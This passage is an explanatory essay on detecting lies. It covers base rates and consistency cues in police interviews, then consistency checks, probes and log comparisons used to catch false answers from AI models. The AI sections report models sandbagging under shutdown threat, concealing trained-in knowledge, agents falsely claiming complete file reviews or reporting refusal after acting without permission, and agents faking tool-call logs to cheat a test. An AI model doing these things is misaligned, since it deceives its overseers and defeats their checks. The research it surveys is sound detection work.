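A stricter cut-off flags fewer honest people but misses more liars. If the police allow only 1% of honest people to be flagged, they wrongly flag 9 employees and correctly flag about 17. Nearly two-thirds of those flagged are liars, but about 83 liars pass.

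Police interviews may have the opposite mixture, since people usually become suspects because of some evidence against them. Some legal psychologists have guessed that about 95% of suspects are guilty. Nobody can check this, and guilt isn't the same as lying, but the guess shows how much the mixture matters.

| Share of people who lie | Flagged people who are liars | Passed people who are honest |
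|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 96% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 95% | 98% | 14% |

In the last row, 86% of suspects who pass are liars, so passing is little reason to clear anyone. An officer who disbelieved every suspect would be right 95% of the time without any skill.

Most experiments use equal numbers of liars and truth tellers, which hides the effect of that ratio on accuracy. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyses Bond and DePaulo's data to examine the implications of this convention. It starts from truth-default theory, which holds that people normally assume others are honest. People who tend to believe others score better when more of the speakers are honest, so a single accuracy figure partly reflects the mix the experimenter chose.

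The estimate of 1.38 is also uncertain. *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* (Brennen and Magnussen, 2022) lists two earlier pooled effects for the Strategic Use of Evidence technique, 1.06 and 1.72. If both describe the gap between liars and truth tellers, the midpoint cut-off would be right 70% of the time with the smaller effect and 81% with the larger. In the company where one employee in ten lies, 21% or 31% of the people flagged would be liars, so most would still be truth tellers.

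### Comparison with earlier counts

The converted values of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 in the table above fall within the range of diagnostic values from experiments published up to 2013. In those experiments, the value of a consistent detail as a sign of honesty ran from 0.5, among the adults who did or didn't visit the zoo, to 2.0, among pairs of children aged 8 to 10. The older figures are based on counts of details and the newer ones on classifying people. They are still comparable because, with a midpoint cut-off, a low score is as strong a sign of lying as a high score is of honesty.

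Inconsistency was a stronger sign of lying in a few of those experiments, with diagnostic values between 4.0 and 8.4. These values all came from Walczyk's rapid automated questions or from the interviews that asked for a route forwards and backwards, and neither resembles an ordinary police interview. A properly conducted eyewitness identification has a diagnostic value of about 15, according to research by Willem Wagenaar and others. Evidence that strong would raise a 10% suspicion to 63%, whereas a low score for statement-evidence consistency raises it to 25%.

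### Small studies and shrinking effects

Researchers disagree about consistency. In a survey of 50 people who had published on signs of lying, not much more than half agreed on any one answer about whether liars are more or less consistent. Small studies are one reason for the disagreement.

The 52 studies in the preprint average 84 participants, or 42 liars and 42 truth tellers, and many researchers divide these further among interview methods. With 42 people in each group, a gap has to be about 0.43 to be statistically significant. If the true gap is 0.22, a study will detect it only about one time in six, and when it does, the measured gap will be at least about twice the true size.

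Journals that prefer significant results make this worse. According to Brennen and Magnussen, simulations in *Lessons From Pinocchio*, by the psychologist Timothy Luke, show that with only a slight bias of this kind, the published research looks just as it would if no verbal or nonverbal sign helped people detect deception. Luke told Smithsonian Magazine, "If we haven't found large effects by now, it's probably because they don't exist."

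Levine (2018), in *Scientific Evidence and Cue Theories in Deception Research*, shows that the measured effects of some deception cues have shrunk over time. A higher-pitched voice had an average effect size of 2.26 in a 1981 review, 0.21 in a 2003 review and 0.18 in a 2006 review. The effect size for dilated pupils fell from 1.49 to 0.39. Cues that researchers had studied more often also tended to have smaller effects.

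Levine attributes much of this to overfitting, which means tuning a rule so closely to one set of data that it fails on another. A researcher might code ten signs in 100 interviews and use a statistical program to find the best combination. Some combination will nearly always separate the liars in that set, but a different one works in the next set. In a training experiment by Levine's own group, three of four signs that earlier research had linked to lying were more common in truths than in lies.

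Deception cues drawn from real cases can still be overfitted to those cases. In 2012 the psychologist Leanne ten Brinke and colleagues studied people who had pleaded on television for the return of a missing relative, some of whom had murdered that relative. Smiles, raised eyebrows, fewer words and tentative language together identified the liars with 90% accuracy. According to UBC Magazine's *Why spotting a liar can be harder than you think*, the same cues did no better than chance when ten Brinke tried them on new cases.

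These problems don't affect the four averages equally. A preference for significant results would tend to create differences rather than hide them, so the between-statement result is relatively safe. The small within-statement effect is the most vulnerable. The statement-evidence effect may well shrink, but it is large. If it were half its size, 0.69, a midpoint cut-off would still be right about 63% of the time, though only 16% of those flagged in the company would be liars.

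There is also better reason to expect this effect to survive further testing than there was for voice pitch. A higher voice is supposed to result from tension, which honest people also feel, whereas only a liar has to fit a false story to evidence that the police are holding back. Levine has called the field a "poster child" for findings that fail to replicate and wants researchers to give up on signs like voice pitch. He thinks better lie detection will come from the content of what people say and its context.

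### How the coding affects the result

Luke also blames flexible definitions. If researchers can decide what counts as a sign after seeing the transcripts, they can find a definition that seems to separate liars from truth-tellers. Consistency is especially vulnerable to this, as the table of Nora's five defensible scores suggested.

The type of score matters as well as the definition. According to *Millennia of legal content criteria of lies and truths*, "consistent" describes a whole account, so a coder can only answer yes or no, but inconsistencies are parts of an account that a coder can count or rate. A yes-or-no score puts a suspect with one contradiction in the same category as a suspect with nine. Counts and ratings keep them apart, so they may detect smaller differences. Some of the disagreement between studies may come from the type of score used rather than from how liars behave.

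Even the strongest cue can become very weak when the materials and coding differ. *A true denial or a false confession?* uses a checklist of content criteria to compare suspects' true statements (n = 257) with false ones (n = 77). On coherence with other evidence, the true statements scored higher by 0.17 standard deviations for the objects and events described, 0.09 for the suspect and 0.02 for the interview. With a gap of 0.17, a random false statement would look less coherent than a random true one about 55% of the time. The gaps for internal coherence were a little larger overall, between 0.16 and 0.35.

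That is far below 1.38, possibly because this checklist applies to finished statements, while the technique in the mock-crime experiments gets suspects to commit to an account before they know the evidence. False confessions could also narrow the gap between true and false confessions, since someone who confesses falsely may repeat facts that the police supplied. The large average probably applies to well-planned interviews, not to every comparison between a statement and a case file.

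### Students who lie on request

Police officers often reject this research because the participants are mostly students who lie on request and risk very little. Nora, by contrast, would lose her job and might go to prison.

In *Lie Detection from Multiple Cues*, Hartwig and Bond (2014) tested whether higher stakes make liars easier to catch, as critics often assume because they expect fear and guilt to show. They used 144 groups of speakers from studies that had predicted lying from at least two cues. They estimated that rules built on one set of statements would be right about 68% of the time on new ones. The table shows the average correlation between predicted and actual lying, where 1 would be perfect prediction.

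| Motivation to be believed | Groups of speakers | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| High | 16 | .55 |
| Moderate | 41 | .48 |
| None beyond the instructions | 86 | .54 |

Highly motivated liars' lies were not significantly easier to detect than students' lies. Most of these liars were covering up a real crime, typically during a criminal investigation. Ease of detection also didn't differ significantly between students and non-students, or between lies told with and without strong emotion.

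Hartwig and Bond's explanation is that pressure affects honest people too. Nora's job is at stake even if she is innocent. Bond and DePaulo's 2006 review found that highly motivated speakers seemed more deceptive to observers whether or not they were lying, so higher stakes could make a detective more suspicious without making him more accurate.

This is a good answer to the claim that laboratory lies are too trivial to study, but a weaker defence of the consistency figures, because Hartwig and Bond measured how well signs worked in combination, not individually. A real suspect might rehearse for days and become more consistent, while a frightened one might give away more through other signs, and the overall accuracy would stay the same. Honest suspects in real cases may have to describe events from months ago, which would narrow the difference in consistency between them and liars. Sixteen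 groups are also too few to rule out a modest effect of motivation.

An experiment by Thomas Ormerod and Coral Dando at international airports, which Levine describes, came closer to working conditions because the security agents were doing their normal job, though the mock passengers were still acting a part. After two weeks of training, the agents screened these mock passengers among ordinary ones. Agents who looked for suspicious behaviour caught 3% of the mock passengers, while those who used a questioning method based on the content of the answers caught about two-thirds.

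Statement-evidence consistency is hard to test in real investigations because researchers often learn who lied from the fingerprints, phone records and camera footage that convicted the person. An account that contradicts those records will count as a lie partly because it contradicts them. The cue would look very accurate even if some of the evidence was wrong, so studies would need to establish guilt from evidence that was not used in the comparison.

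### One statement at a time

Brennen and Magnussen's main objection, which would remain even if every experiment were large and realistic, is that a difference between groups doesn't tell a detective which group one person belongs to. They compare the problem to judging whether a piece of string is long without any other string to measure it against. If an interviewee contradicts herself twice, the detective has no way to tell whether that is a lot.

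Judges in experiments do have such a scale, because they usually assess several statements and can learn what is normal for that set. Brennen and Magnussen suggest training people in a method and then counting only each person's first verdict, which would probably lower the accuracy reported for many methods. They also doubt that a method with 80% accuracy would be much use in a single case, because it would fall far short of proof beyond reasonable doubt.

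They make an exception for late and gradual disclosure of evidence, which they think is the most promising method that people can use without a computer. It is meant to produce a specific contradiction that the detective can show to Nora and investigate, so he doesn't have to decide whether her score is high or low.

They go further in their closing advice and say that a person is lying if a statement is inconsistent with the evidence or with the person's other statements. The claim about other statements is too strong, because honest people also contradict themselves, as the police students did when they described a short film.

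Innocent participants sometimes contradicted the evidence too, so Brennen and Magnussen recommend treating a contradiction as a reason to investigate further, not as proof of guilt. If Nora's account contradicted a door log, the detective could first check whether anyone else had used her door card that day.

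## Consistency checks on AI systems

People who use AI, like detectives, often have to judge answers they can't look up. The language models behind chatbots can produce false answers that are as fluent as true ones. Several research teams have tried to detect false answers by checking whether a model's answers agree with one another, and one team justified its method with research on human interviews.

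### Rebuilding the question from the answer

*InterrogateLLM* (Yehuda, Malkiel and colleagues, 2024) tests a model's answer by checking whether it leads back to the original question. Suppose the researchers ask a model who acted in a certain film, and it replies with a list of names. They put the list into a fresh conversation, with the same model or another one, and ask for the question that the list answers. They do this five times and measure how close the rebuilt questions are to the original. A correct list should lead back to the same film, while an invented one will more often lead to a different film, or to a different one each time.

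The method was tested on questions about film casts, book authors and capital cities. The smaller of two Llama-2 models, which are now several generations old, got 87% of the film casts wrong. On its answers, the best version of the method reached a balanced accuracy of 81%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of false answers that a method flags as false and the share of true answers that it accepts as true, so guessing scores 50%. SelfCheckGPT, an earlier method that compares an answer with other answers to the same question, reached 63%.

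In their introduction, Yehuda and colleagues justify this approach by claiming that inconsistencies strongly indicate that a person is not telling the truth. They cite Brewer and colleagues' 1999 study of a simulated robbery and Dianiska and Meissner's scavenger hunt experiment, but neither supports the claim well. Brewer's witnesses were all sincere, so their accounts can't show how liars behave, and Dianiska and Meissner found only a modest difference in repetitions between true and false stories. Yehuda and colleagues also cite Granhag and Strömwall's three interviews in eleven days as an example of repeated questioning, but the liars in that experiment did not contradict themselves.

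Yehuda and colleagues acknowledge that some liars stay consistent and that honest people sometimes don't. The poor fit with the human research doesn't count against their results, because they tested the method on models. But those tests used invented answers, which AI researchers call hallucinations. A model that makes up a cast because it can't produce the real one is more like a student guessing in an exam than a suspect hiding the truth.

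### Guesses, sincere errors and lies

When a language model writes, it gives each possible next word a probability and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same question can therefore produce different answers. A setting called temperature controls how much they vary.

Suppose the detective asks a chatbot in which year the Italian place in Mill Street opened, and it gives the wrong year. There are at least three ways this could happen:

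- **A guess.** The model learned nothing about the restaurant and spreads its probability evenly over five plausible years. The chance that five separate answers all agree is then only 1 in 625.
- **A stable sincere error.** A website gave the wrong year, and the model learned it in training. It will give that year nearly every time, like an honest witness with a false memory.
- **A deliberate lie.** The restaurant runs the chatbot and has instructed it to exaggerate the restaurant's age. The same model gives the right year in an ordinary conversation, but it tells every customer the same false one.

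A self-consistency check involves asking an AI model the same question several times and treating disagreement among its answers as a sign of error. This usually detects guesses but misses sincere errors and lies, because in both cases the answers agree.

One widely used version, semantic entropy, groups answers that mean the same thing and measures how widely the answers spread across the groups:

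H = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the share of answers in each group. If ten answers all give the same year, H is 0. If five give one year, three another and two a third, H is 1.03. The higher H is, the less the user should trust the answer.

### Errors that stay the same

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied stable errors in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They took a model's most probable answer to a question and drew 15 more at random. They called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing and were wrong, and inconsistent if the answers varied.

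They then used AUROC to measure how well semantic entropy separated each kind of error from correct answers. AUROC is the chance that a method gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Model | Inconsistent errors, science questions | Self-consistent errors, science questions | Inconsistent errors, trivia | Self-consistent errors, trivia |
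|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Qwen 2.5 (14B) | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.44 |
| Mistral (12B) | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.91 | 0.45 |

The low figures for self-consistent errors follow almost from the definition. The researchers selected errors where the answers never varied, while correct answers sometimes do, so a method that looks for variation has to fail. The frequency of these errors is more informative. Tan and colleagues counted them in nine models of different sizes. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more.

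Suppose a weaker and a stronger model each answer 1,000 questions, and a check accepts an answer only if five attempts agree. In this hypothetical example, right answers pass 90% of the time, guesses pass 5% of the time, and stable errors always pass.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 800 | 900 |
| Guesses | 120 | 20 |
| Stable errors | 80 | 80 |
| Wrong answers before the check | 20% | 10% |
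| Wrong answers among those that pass | 11% | 9% |

The check nearly halves the weaker model's error rate but does little for the stronger one, because most of the stronger model's errors recur each time the question is repeated, so asking fifty times instead of five wouldn't help.

Asking a different model might help detect self-consistent errors, in which a model repeatedly gives the same wrong answer. When one Qwen model made such an error, a larger Llama model consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues used this to improve a classifier that detects errors from a model's internal activity. For the Llama 3.1 model on science questions, adding a second model's internal activity raised the AUROC for self-consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87.

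### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested two Qwen3 models that can run with reasoning on or off. Both modes use the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so differences between the modes must come from the reasoning. Each model answered 1,171 problems eight times in each mode.

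Althoubi measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem coincide. If a model gives n wrong answers, of which nₐ are the particular answer a, the chance that two of them match is:

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) ÷ n(n − 1)

For example, if four of six wrong answers are "12" and the other two are "15" and "20", C is (4 × 3) ÷ (6 × 5), or 0.4. C rose in all ten comparisons when reasoning was on, typically by about 0.13. For the larger model, C rose from 0.30 to 0.49 on one set of competition mathematics problems.

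Wrong answers that coincide more often are harder for a self-consistency check to catch. But the models also made fewer mistakes in reasoning mode. The share of problems they got wrong more often than right fell from 37% to 14%, and Althoubi found that the two effects roughly cancelled out.

The paper's results are less negative than its title suggests. On the competition problems, agreement among answers still predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.96, with or without reasoning. Agreement can be a much worse guide on other questions. Althoubi cites a study in which GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, was wrong 48% of the time on hard science questions even when more than 80% of its answers agreed, though that study relied on runs that students submitted.

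### When a contradiction might be a lie

Researchers who study lying in AI need to know what a model "believes", but nobody can observe that directly. They usually treat the answer a model gives in a neutral conversation as its belief. If the model gives a different, false answer under pressure, they call it a lie.

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) used this method to collect about 200,000 labelled examples for *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a study from an Anthropic research programme. In one setting, a model had to find a winning chess move. It found the move when told in its instructions that it was a strong chess player, but chose a worse one when told that a rating above 1,200 would lead to permanent shutdown. When the researchers then asked a question such as "Are you sure?", the model stuck to the worse move.

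This procedure uses a consistency check only to decide which examples count as lies. It needs someone who knows the true answer and can ask the same question with and without pressure. Most chatbot users can't do that, because they don't know what instructions the chatbot has received.

Even with those advantages, contradictions were an unreliable guide to deception, since a model's answer, like a human witness's, may change for innocent reasons. A second model, GPT-5, reviewed the labels with full information about each case and changed about a quarter of them. Many of the doubtful cases involved sycophancy, where a model changes its answer to agree with the user. Adding a hint about the user's opinion sometimes changed the answer at random, either towards the user's view or away from it, but the original rule had counted every change towards the user as a lie. Hopkins and colleagues also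 suggest that a model playing a company's press officer may hold different beliefs while it plays that role.

Repeating the question can also catch lies that a model tells only some of the time. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of whether models contradict their beliefs under pressure, includes a stricter score that counts a model as lying if it lies in any of ten attempts. A model that lies 10% of the time would have a 65% chance of lying at least once in ten attempts. But an honest model that gives a wrong answer by chance 3% of the time would have a 26% chance of being counted as lying.

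Some evidence suggests that a model's deceptive answers vary more than its honest ones, the opposite of what the repeat versus reconstruct hypothesis predicts for people. When *Think Before You Lie* (2026) reworded the dilemmas it had given models, many deceptive answers became honest, but honest answers rarely changed. Rewording a question may still not be a useful general test for lies, because the models had no hidden goal to protect in these dilemmas, and a model that chooses a dishonest option when the choice is close may be undecided.

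Models also differ a lot in how well they keep up a lie. In *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks* (2025), researchers told models to deceive and then asked a follow-up question. The table counts only questions that the models could answer correctly without that instruction.

| Model | Lies in the first answer | Still deceptive in the follow-up | Deceptive and consistent with the first lie |
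|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 244 | 198 | 173 |
| A Gemini model | 544 | 39 | 23 |

A follow-up question would have exposed nearly all of the Gemini model's lies but less than a third of GPT-4o's.

### Lie detectors that don't compare answers

Most lie detectors for AI don't test consistency. Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea of detecting lies with unrelated follow-up questions in *How to Catch an AI Liar*. After a suspected lie, they asked a model 48 fixed yes-or-no questions, some of them nonsense, such as whether "swift idea quakes" are green. They reset the conversation after each question, so no answer could influence the next. They then used a statistical classifier to detect patterns of answers typical of models that had just lied.

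The classifier doesn't check whether the answers agree with the lie or with one another. Questioning the model about the lie would not have worked well, because GPT-3.5 reaffirmed its lies in more than 80% of follow-ups without being told to.

The AI Security Institute, a British government body, tested this method and three others in June 2026 (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026, *Did you lie?*). Some lies came from models instructed to lie, and others from models the researchers had trained to hide something. One trained model, for example, used feminine grammar when translating a user's sentence into French, but denied having any information about the user's gender when asked. The table shows the typical balanced accuracy of three detectors on the same base models before and after this training.

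| Detector | What it examines | Lies on instruction | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | Internal activity while the model writes its answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | Internal activity when the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | How probable the model makes "yes" and "no" in 50 follow-ups | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A probe is a simple classifier applied to the numbers a model computes as it runs. None of the three probes compares one answer with another. For the Did-You-Lie probe, the model is asked whether it lied, but the classifier uses only the model's internal activity, not its yes-or-no answer.

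The fourth detector, which comes closest to a consistency test, was another AI model that read the suspect model's written reasoning as well as its answer. It reached 0.82 on trained lies. In one example, the suspect model wrote in its reasoning that the user was female and that it should deny knowing this, then denied it in its answer. Comparing the reasoning with the answer is a check of within-statement consistency, except that a human suspect would keep such reasoning private.

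The figure of 0.82 probably overstates how well the method works. The researchers kept only examples in which the hidden belief appeared in the model's reasoning, because they needed evidence that the model was lying. If a model's reasoning contained no such clues, the judge would have less to compare.

Other 2026 tests of detectors that look inside a model had mixed results. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), a probe separated one trained model's denials of its hidden goal from its honest answers almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.997. But the probe still scored 0.745 on the same comparison when the model had no goal to hide, so it may have been responding partly to the topic of the questions.

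von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tried eight existing probes on models that played characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. The Did-You-Lie probe had an AUROC of 0.90 when the false answers came from the character and the true ones from an ordinary assistant. This fell to 0.33 when both kinds of answer followed the same character instructions. Many of the probes seemed to track whether an answer obeyed instructions instead of whether it was true.

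Consistency did play a part in how they defined a lie. They asked the ordinary assistant each question five times and treated its answer as a belief only if it stayed the same. They then dropped the questions it consistently got wrong, which kept sincere but consistent errors out of the test.

Hopkins and colleagues had a similar problem with detectors trained to judge whether a model had lied. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on kinds of lies included in training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on new kinds. The detectors had probably learned what particular lies look like. Larger models often did better without special training, especially when the researchers asked whether "the AI in this conversation" had lied instead of asking "did you lie?".

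### How far the comparison with suspects holds

Most of the human interviewing techniques have a rough counterpart in AI research or practice, but each pair differs in some important way.

| Human technique | AI counterpart | Important difference |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the suspect again | Putting the question to fresh copies of the model | The copies don't remember earlier answers |
| Asking for the story backwards | Rebuilding the question from the answer | The method looks for invention, not mental strain |
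| Interviewing partners separately | Asking different models | The models can't confer, but may have learned from the same texts |
| Asking unanticipated questions | Asking unrelated or very detailed follow-ups | Questions cost little, and nobody knows how much they strain a model |
| Finding what a witness said before the case began | Comparing a neutral answer with one under pressure | Engineers can create the neutral conversation whenever they like |
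| Withholding evidence | Comparing an agent's report with its log | The agent may already have the evidence in front of it |

#### Copies with no memory

An engineer can start a new conversation with a copy of an AI model that has no record of the previous one. This removes one of a human liar's main advantages in repeated interviews, the ability to remember earlier answers and repeat them.

However, the copies can tell the same story even when it is false. They share the same weights and often the same instructions, so they resemble suspects who agreed on everything before the police separated them. If a company's instructions specify a false reason for a product recall, every copy can give that reason.

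If the instructions only tell the model to hide the real reason, each copy has to invent a false one, and these may conflict. Asking many copies about details that the instructions don't cover would then be like asking Nora and Tom where the restaurant door was. This is an inference from the human research, and nobody seems to have tested it on models with hidden goals. The method could fail because the copies share the same weights and may invent the same thing. Althoubi's results suggest that reasoning makes this more likely, although the wrong answers in that study were mistakes rather than lies.

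#### Why honest answers vary

Honest people's accounts change because their memories change. An AI model starts each conversation from the same weights, so its memory does not fade between interviews. Its answers vary because of random sampling and differences in how people word the question.

Rewording a question can have little effect on a model's answers. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that paraphrasing questions from a test of common misconceptions changed the share of GPT-4.1's answers in each of three grades by less than 3 percentage points. For the smallest model, the largest shift was nearly 9 points. These are overall shares, so individual answers could have changed in opposite directions and offset each other. In *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025), strong models answered nearly all "yes" or nearly all "no" to reworded versions of a question, while weaker ones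 split their answers more evenly.

If capable honest models rarely contradict themselves, a contradiction should be a stronger warning sign in a model than in a person. But that is also an inference, and a contradiction could come from an error as well as a lie. The large share of labels that Hopkins and colleagues had to revise is a reason for caution. Even if contradictions are a stronger warning sign in models, agreement is no more reassuring, because a stable error or a fixed lie will look the same as a true answer.

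Some human studies found that truth tellers add more new details than liars do, but this probably doesn't carry over to AI models. A model that adds details in a new conversation has only sampled a different response, so the new details are weak evidence about its honesty. No one appears to have tested this.

#### Cheap questions

A police interview can take hours, and the suspect may get tired or call a lawyer. An engineer can ask a model a thousand questions with little effort, which should make it easier to find one that a lying model can't answer consistently.

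*PICon* (2026) shows what such questioning might look like. An AI interrogator treats another AI's claimed identity as a fabrication and looks for contradictions and claims that don't match reality. If the subject claims to have a job, the interrogator eventually asks for the company, job title, manager's name, office location and route to work. But the test measures how well an AI can play a consistent person, not whether it is honest.

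*Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026) adapts several police interviewing methods, including withholding evidence, to question a language model and learn whether it encountered a particular person or thing in its training data. The paper therefore doesn't show whether these methods catch lies.

Asking more questions also produces more false alarms. If an honest model contradicts itself on 1% of questions, a thousand questions will produce about ten contradictions. An investigator would need to know how often honest models contradict themselves on comparable questions before treating ten contradictions as suspicious.

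It is also unclear whether difficult requests, such as telling a story backwards, strain a model as they strain a person. A model has the whole conversation as text, and a reasoning model can work through its cover story before each answer. The human research gives little reason to expect mental load to expose a lying model, and settling the question would need direct tests.

#### Claiming not to know

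A human liar can avoid contradictions by saying "I don't remember", and a model can do something similar by claiming that it lacks an ability. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues formally that behavioural tests can't expose this kind of lie. If a model falsely claims that it can tell two things apart, a test that shows it both will expose the claim, because the model can't give the right answer for each. But if it can tell them apart and claims that it can't, it can behave exactly like a model without the ability, and no test of its behaviour will prove that it has the ability.

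A model that plays chess well could lose every game the way a weak player would. Hopkins and colleagues found the better move only because the model played honestly when it was not threatened with shutdown. A model that suspected a test in both conditions could play badly in both, and its moves would be consistent.

#### Training for consistency

Unlike a detective questioning a suspect, developers train the models they check. If they reward a model for giving the same answer every time, it can earn the reward equally well by telling the truth or by always repeating the same falsehood.

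If developers used a consistency check to detect lies and then trained models to pass it, the models might learn to lie more consistently. The check would then look more successful while catching fewer lies. This is an inference, not a result. Developers can easily reduce the risk by keeping some checks out of training and using them only for testing.

*Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) proposes measuring a model's credibility by its consistency across contexts. A measure like this is most useful while no one is training models to do well on it.

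### Checking an agent's report against its log

Comparing a suspect's account with evidence worked much better for detecting human liars than comparing statements with one another. A similar check is possible for AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks, because the software that runs an agent records each file it opens and each command it runs. Suppose the detective asks an agent to read 40 witness statements, and it opens only 25 but reports that it has read them all. Asking again may produce the same report, but the log shows that the agent never opened the other 15.

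*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' reports with their logs for twelve models, including 2026 versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini. The agents had to review sets of files, such as a company's code or a collection of mathematical proofs. The researchers counted a file as opened even if the agent had seen only one line unique to it.

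The agent left at least one file unopened in 774 of the 1,140 reviews (68%). It claimed to have read everything in 409 of those incomplete reviews, didn't mention the gap in 213, and admitted that the review was incomplete in only 152. The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file.

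These rates come from five demanding tasks. Smyth and colleagues chose large sets of files partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so the rates don't apply to every job people give agents.

A false report is also not necessarily a lie. An agent may delegate part of a review to another agent and pass on its false claim without checking, much as an honest witness might repeat what someone else said. Why the report is false matters less to someone relying on the review than the fact that files were not opened. Smyth and colleagues chose to measure false reports without judging intent. They suggest that training may reward reports that look complete, for instance if the people or models that grade an agent's work can't see what it did.

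Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied 5,851 real developer sessions with coding agents and found that the agents' final reports mentioned only about one action in eleven. Many of these omissions must be harmless, since few developers want to read about every file an agent opened. In human interviews, too, a missing detail is a weaker sign of deception than a contradiction.

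More worryingly, reports became more like the agent's original plan as its actions departed from that plan. A developer who read such a report would tend to learn what the agent had meant to do instead of what it did. The researchers could not determine how often the reports were false. They used another AI model to judge whether the log supported each claim, but it agreed with human coding on only 55 of 99 claims and accepted far too many of the agents' claims, so they drew no conclusions from its verdicts. This is a reason for caution about automating the comparison.

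#### Showing the agent its log

Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *The Agent Knew*, tried something similar to early disclosure of evidence with AI agents in simulated tasks. Some agents acted without permission, then asked for it as if they had not yet acted, and finally reported that they couldn't complete the task because the request was refused. Showing agents the true record of their actions before they reported reduced the share of these false reports only from 80% to 71%.

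Most of these agents contradicted the log even after seeing it, so early disclosure may help AI agents less than it helps human liars to tell a story that fits the evidence. But the experiment only compared agents that saw the log with agents that didn't. It had no condition in which someone withheld the log and then confronted the agent with it, because it wasn't designed to test when to disclose evidence.

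The comparison with Nora is also weaker because she doesn't know about the fingerprint. An agent usually has the evidence already, since its earlier actions are part of the text it works from. The questioner would have an advantage only if the agent didn't expect anyone to check its logs, which is hard to arrange if such checks are routine. No one has tested whether it helps to ask an agent for specific details before mentioning the log.

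Routine checks may still be more useful than surprise ones. An operator with the full log doesn't need to trick the agent into a contradiction, and can compare every report with the record instead of only those that seem suspicious. Honest human suspects can forget what they did, but an honest agent with access to its own record has less reason to forget.

However, a log can expose a false report only if the agent can't rewrite it. Smyth and colleagues describe a 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a test. According to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, the agents expected the scorer to inspect their records and tried out ways to tamper with them. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear signs of faked tool calls. Operators therefore need to record an agent's actions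 somewhere it has no access to.
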